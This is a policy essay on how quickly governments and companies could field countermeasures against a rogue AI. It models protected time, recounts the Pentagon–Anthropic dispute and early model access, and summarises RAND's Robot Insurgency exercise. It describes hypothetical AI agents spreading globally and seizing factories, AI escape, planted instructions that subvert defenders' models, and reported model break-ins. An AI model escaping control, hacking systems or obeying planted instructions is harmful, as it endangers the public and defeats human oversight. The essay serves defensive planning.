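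Courtney thinks the Barrier Removal Board will help only case by case, after something has already gone wrong. He would prefer a standing process that normally lets one service accept a model another has approved. The board also meets only monthly, so an obstacle that appears at a random time waits about 15 days on average, unless officials call a special session. Against an adversary with a workaround time (R) of one day, that wait alone would limit the protected share to about 6%.

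Adaptation can go much faster once staff have an approved model. By April, users had built more than 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil, many with a tool that lets people describe what they want in ordinary language. The total doesn't show how many of these agents work well. They mostly seem to do office work, but some office work counts toward fielding time (D). A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the time needed to draft statements of work from weeks to hours, which helped secure $1 million in last-minute funding. Pentagon officials picked that example, so it is probably better than typical.

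Hegseth's strategy also includes Open Arsenal, a project meant to turn technical intelligence about an adversary into weapons within hours. Another project, Swarm Forge, took new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days, according to the Department of War. That is fast for the Pentagon, but an adversary with an R of one day could change its methods 90 times in that period.

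### When a supplier and the Pentagon disagree

Defenders can also lose access to a model they already have. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted contracts to allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion:

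- On February 24, 2026, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept the new terms within three days.
- On February 26, Anthropic refused.
- On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk.
- On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

An office that relied on Claude therefore had until September 2 to replace it. If adding another supplier took 203 days, as it did for ChatGPT, the office would have gone 23 days without a model.

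The courts have so far disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted legally. In August a federal judge in California ruled against it, finding that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the case was still open in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

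One part of the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's technology. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites two sources who said in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. The NSA apparently found the model too useful to give up, but a smaller, less influential agency might have had to stop at once.

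### Giving defenders a head start

Mythos Preview is also an example of early access. Anthropic limited the model to about 40 organisations because of its hacking abilities, and the NSA was reportedly using it to find software flaws (Kanchwala, 2026, *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). By June, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly teaching NSA staff to use it and building custom applications with them (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). Those applications were for attack, but the same arrangement would suit defence just as well. It is similar to how the Ukrainian units work, with programmers beside the drone crews.

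OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on June 26. The US government had asked OpenAI to share the model only with a small group of trusted partners at first, and general release followed on July 9, according to 9to5Mac. Notebookcheck explains that OpenAI considered the model particularly good at finding and fixing flaws, which helps defenders but is dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI doesn't want this kind of government control over access to become permanent.

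The preview gave those partners a 13-day head start. A partner that needed 30 days to deploy the model would still have been unprepared for the first 17 days after the general release. A longer preview would help, but it would also delay access for thousands of smaller organisations that have networks to defend.

Early access to unreleased models matters more if the rogue AI is one of them. Defenders limited to public models would face an AI more capable than their own tools. A trusted group that already had the same unreleased model, and had connected it to its networks, would at least start with an equally capable AI.

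Sharing a model early also gives more people a chance to leak it. Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). If each of 40 organisations had an independent 1% chance of giving access to an unauthorised user, the chance that at least one would do so is 33%.

### RAND's exercise on a rogue AI

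A defender with a good tool still has to know who is attacking. RAND, an American policy research organisation, explored that problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 players spend two hours acting as the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with different players, held over two months from the spring of 2025.

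The players' first turn begins after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, about a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through networks around the world, and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

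In every run, the right response seemed to depend on the attacker. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government that mobilised against China in the first week would have trouble asking for that help a week later.

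If tracing a real attack also took a week and everything afterwards were instant, D would be seven days, and with an R of one day the protected share would be at most 12.5%. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was attacking, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening defences around military communications. Defenders can start on these while the investigation continues.

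The players also found that they lacked basic tools. They wanted to study the hostile model quickly, but most experts work for AI companies, and the government would need the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing there. To shut down only the most dangerous machines, as they wanted, they needed to know which machines were in use, which were most vulnerable and how to reach their makers, some of whom were abroad. Some players suggested building off switches into the hardware, because a machine under an AI's control might ignore a software command. Others worried about security and civil rights.

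The players also had no plan to follow. They thought the United States hadn't worked out how to find, track and shut down compromised systems on this scale. They wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China that the two governments had already practised using. In one run, players pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet systems they needed to coordinate. In two runs, players argued over whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since civilians might also wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

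An exercise like this is good for showing which tools experienced people want and don't have. It is much less useful for judging how likely the crisis is, because RAND's researchers decided in advance that the AI would spread so far. It can't measure D either, since the script supplied the attacker's identity after a week. RAND's figures add up to 50 participants, 33 of them analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and one run had only one current or former official among its 12 players. RAND plans further runs in which players may have some of the missing tools, which should better test whether those tools change anyone's decisions.

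### Last resorts and riding out an attack

Some players considered weapons as extreme as an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three options for countering an AI that had already spread around the world and posed an immediate, catastrophic threat: using such a pulse, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he concluded that none was reliable and that all could do enormous damage.

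A pulse or an internet shutdown would also cut off hospitals, power companies and the defenders themselves. Leaders would probably hesitate for days before ordering either, and the delay would count towards D. Specialised AI is more likely to be used early because it needn't hurt everyone else, but defenders would have to build and test it first.

RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) puts more weight on withstanding an attack. Frelinger and Mueller are mainly concerned with rival states racing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at any intellectual task. They draw on the Cold War developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Their strategy is to make the U.S. AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons, not to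 win the race or slow it down.

Both measures would help against a rogue AI. Resilience lengthens R and limits the damage until defenders have a countermeasure, and an organisation used to countering fast-changing weapons should have a shorter D. Deterrence is harder to apply to a rogue AI. A government can be deterred because it has territory and people to lose, but nobody knows what a rogue AI would fear losing, or whether it would believe a threat.

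### Three ways to raise the protected share

The figures below are illustrative. They start with a defender who needs 30 days to field a countermeasure and an AI that gets around it in one day.

| Illustrative case | R | D | Protected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 day | 30 days | 3% |
| Halve fielding time | 1 day | 15 days | 6% |
| Cut fielding time to one day | 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
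| Build systems that are harder to get into | 30 days | 30 days | 50% |
| Prepare in advance for half of the threats | 1 day | 15.5 days on average | 6% |
| Prepare in advance for nine threats in ten | 1 day | 3.9 days on average | 20% |
| Harder systems, and preparation for half of the threats | 30 days | 15.5 days on average | 66% |

Halving D would be an impressive reform at the Pentagon, but here it gains only three percentage points. Reducing D to one day would require defenders to apply software fixes almost immediately and to agree in advance who may disconnect which systems. A well-run technology company might manage this, but it is hard to imagine every hospital and water utility in a country doing so.

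Preparation helps less than one might expect and can't be the whole defence. If a prepared countermeasure takes one day to switch on and an unprepared one takes 30, as assumed in the table, one surprise attack leaves the defender exposed for as long as 30 expected attacks combined. A clever adversary would also look for attacks the defender hasn't prepared for. Preparation is still worth paying for because it is often cheap and works well against known methods, the only kind that Britain's cyber agency had seen in the AI-assisted attacks of 2026.

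Making systems harder to attack looks like the best of the three options when those systems control physical equipment. If a water company can work its valves by hand and keeps an offline copy of its control software, better hacking alone won't stop the water for long. The AI would also need people or machines on site, and those can't be copied the way software can. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

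Resilience is expensive and slow to build, though. A country can't install manual controls in thousands of plants during a crisis, and if the money had to come through a budget process like the Pentagon's, the work might not start for two years. Resilience also helps less in purely digital systems, where an offline backup can restore a company's records but can't make stolen data secret again.

### Whether companies would lead the defence

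One could object that the Pentagon's delays hardly matter, because private companies would do most of the defending. They own most of the networks, employ most of the experts and can update their software in hours. Google's commercial customers got Gemini 3.1 Pro eight weeks before the Pentagon did.

The objection is mostly right about detecting intruders and repairing software. Suppose a company can repair each flaw in six hours and the AI needs a day to find the next one. The company is protected 80% of the time without government help. But if the attack comes from machines in somebody else's data centre, and the order to disconnect them takes another five days, the company is protected only 16% of the time.

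Companies can't issue that order, negotiate with China, or decide whether an attack is an act of war. They may also lack the secret intelligence needed to trace an attack. Military networks would still need protecting, as would small organisations that no supplier is watching closely.

Companies' interests don't always match the public's. The owner of a compromised data centre bears the whole cost of switching it off but suffers only a small part of the harm its machines cause. The developer of an escaped model may hope to recover it before anyone finds out. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but governments would be unwise to depend on every developer doing the same.

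The most useful thing a government could do may therefore be to agree early with the large companies on whom to call, what information they will share and who can order a shutdown, and then to practise these arrangements. This would require very little money and no new weapons.

### Whether defenders can trust their own AI

A defender in a hurry may put a model in charge of a network before anyone knows how it will behave. Hegseth accepted some of that danger when he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "imperfect alignment" means that a model may not do what its users intend. His department was less willing to accept risk from suppliers. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared the company might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform national security tasks.

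The danger is greater if the adversary is a rogue AI. The defenders' model might be a copy of it, or a similar model trained in the same way, and could have the same faults. The adversary might also tamper with the defenders' model or plant instructions in the data it reads. According to Courtney, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a policy on such threats and set up a team to develop standards for assessing models.

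Testing takes time, so testing that doubles D is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the average time that countermeasures work. It would do so if more than half of the untested tools were useless and testing weeded them out. But this calculation assumes that bad tools do no harm. A tool that can disconnect machines could shut down a hospital, by mistake or on purpose, which is a good reason to test it even when the calculation is close.

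Defenders can also avoid relying on a single model. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* points out that users can get a second and third opinion because Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT are all on GenAI.mil. Having several suppliers also reduces the disruption if one of them has a dispute with the government. Using several models offers less protection if they all learned from similar data and miss the same attack.

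Human review adds less delay than people tend to assume. If R and D are both one day, adding an hour for a person to review the AI's proposed action lowers the protected share from 50% to 49%. But nobody could review thousands of actions an hour, so the AI would have to be allowed to isolate a single laptop on its own, since a technician can easily reconnect it, while a person decides whether to cut off a power station.
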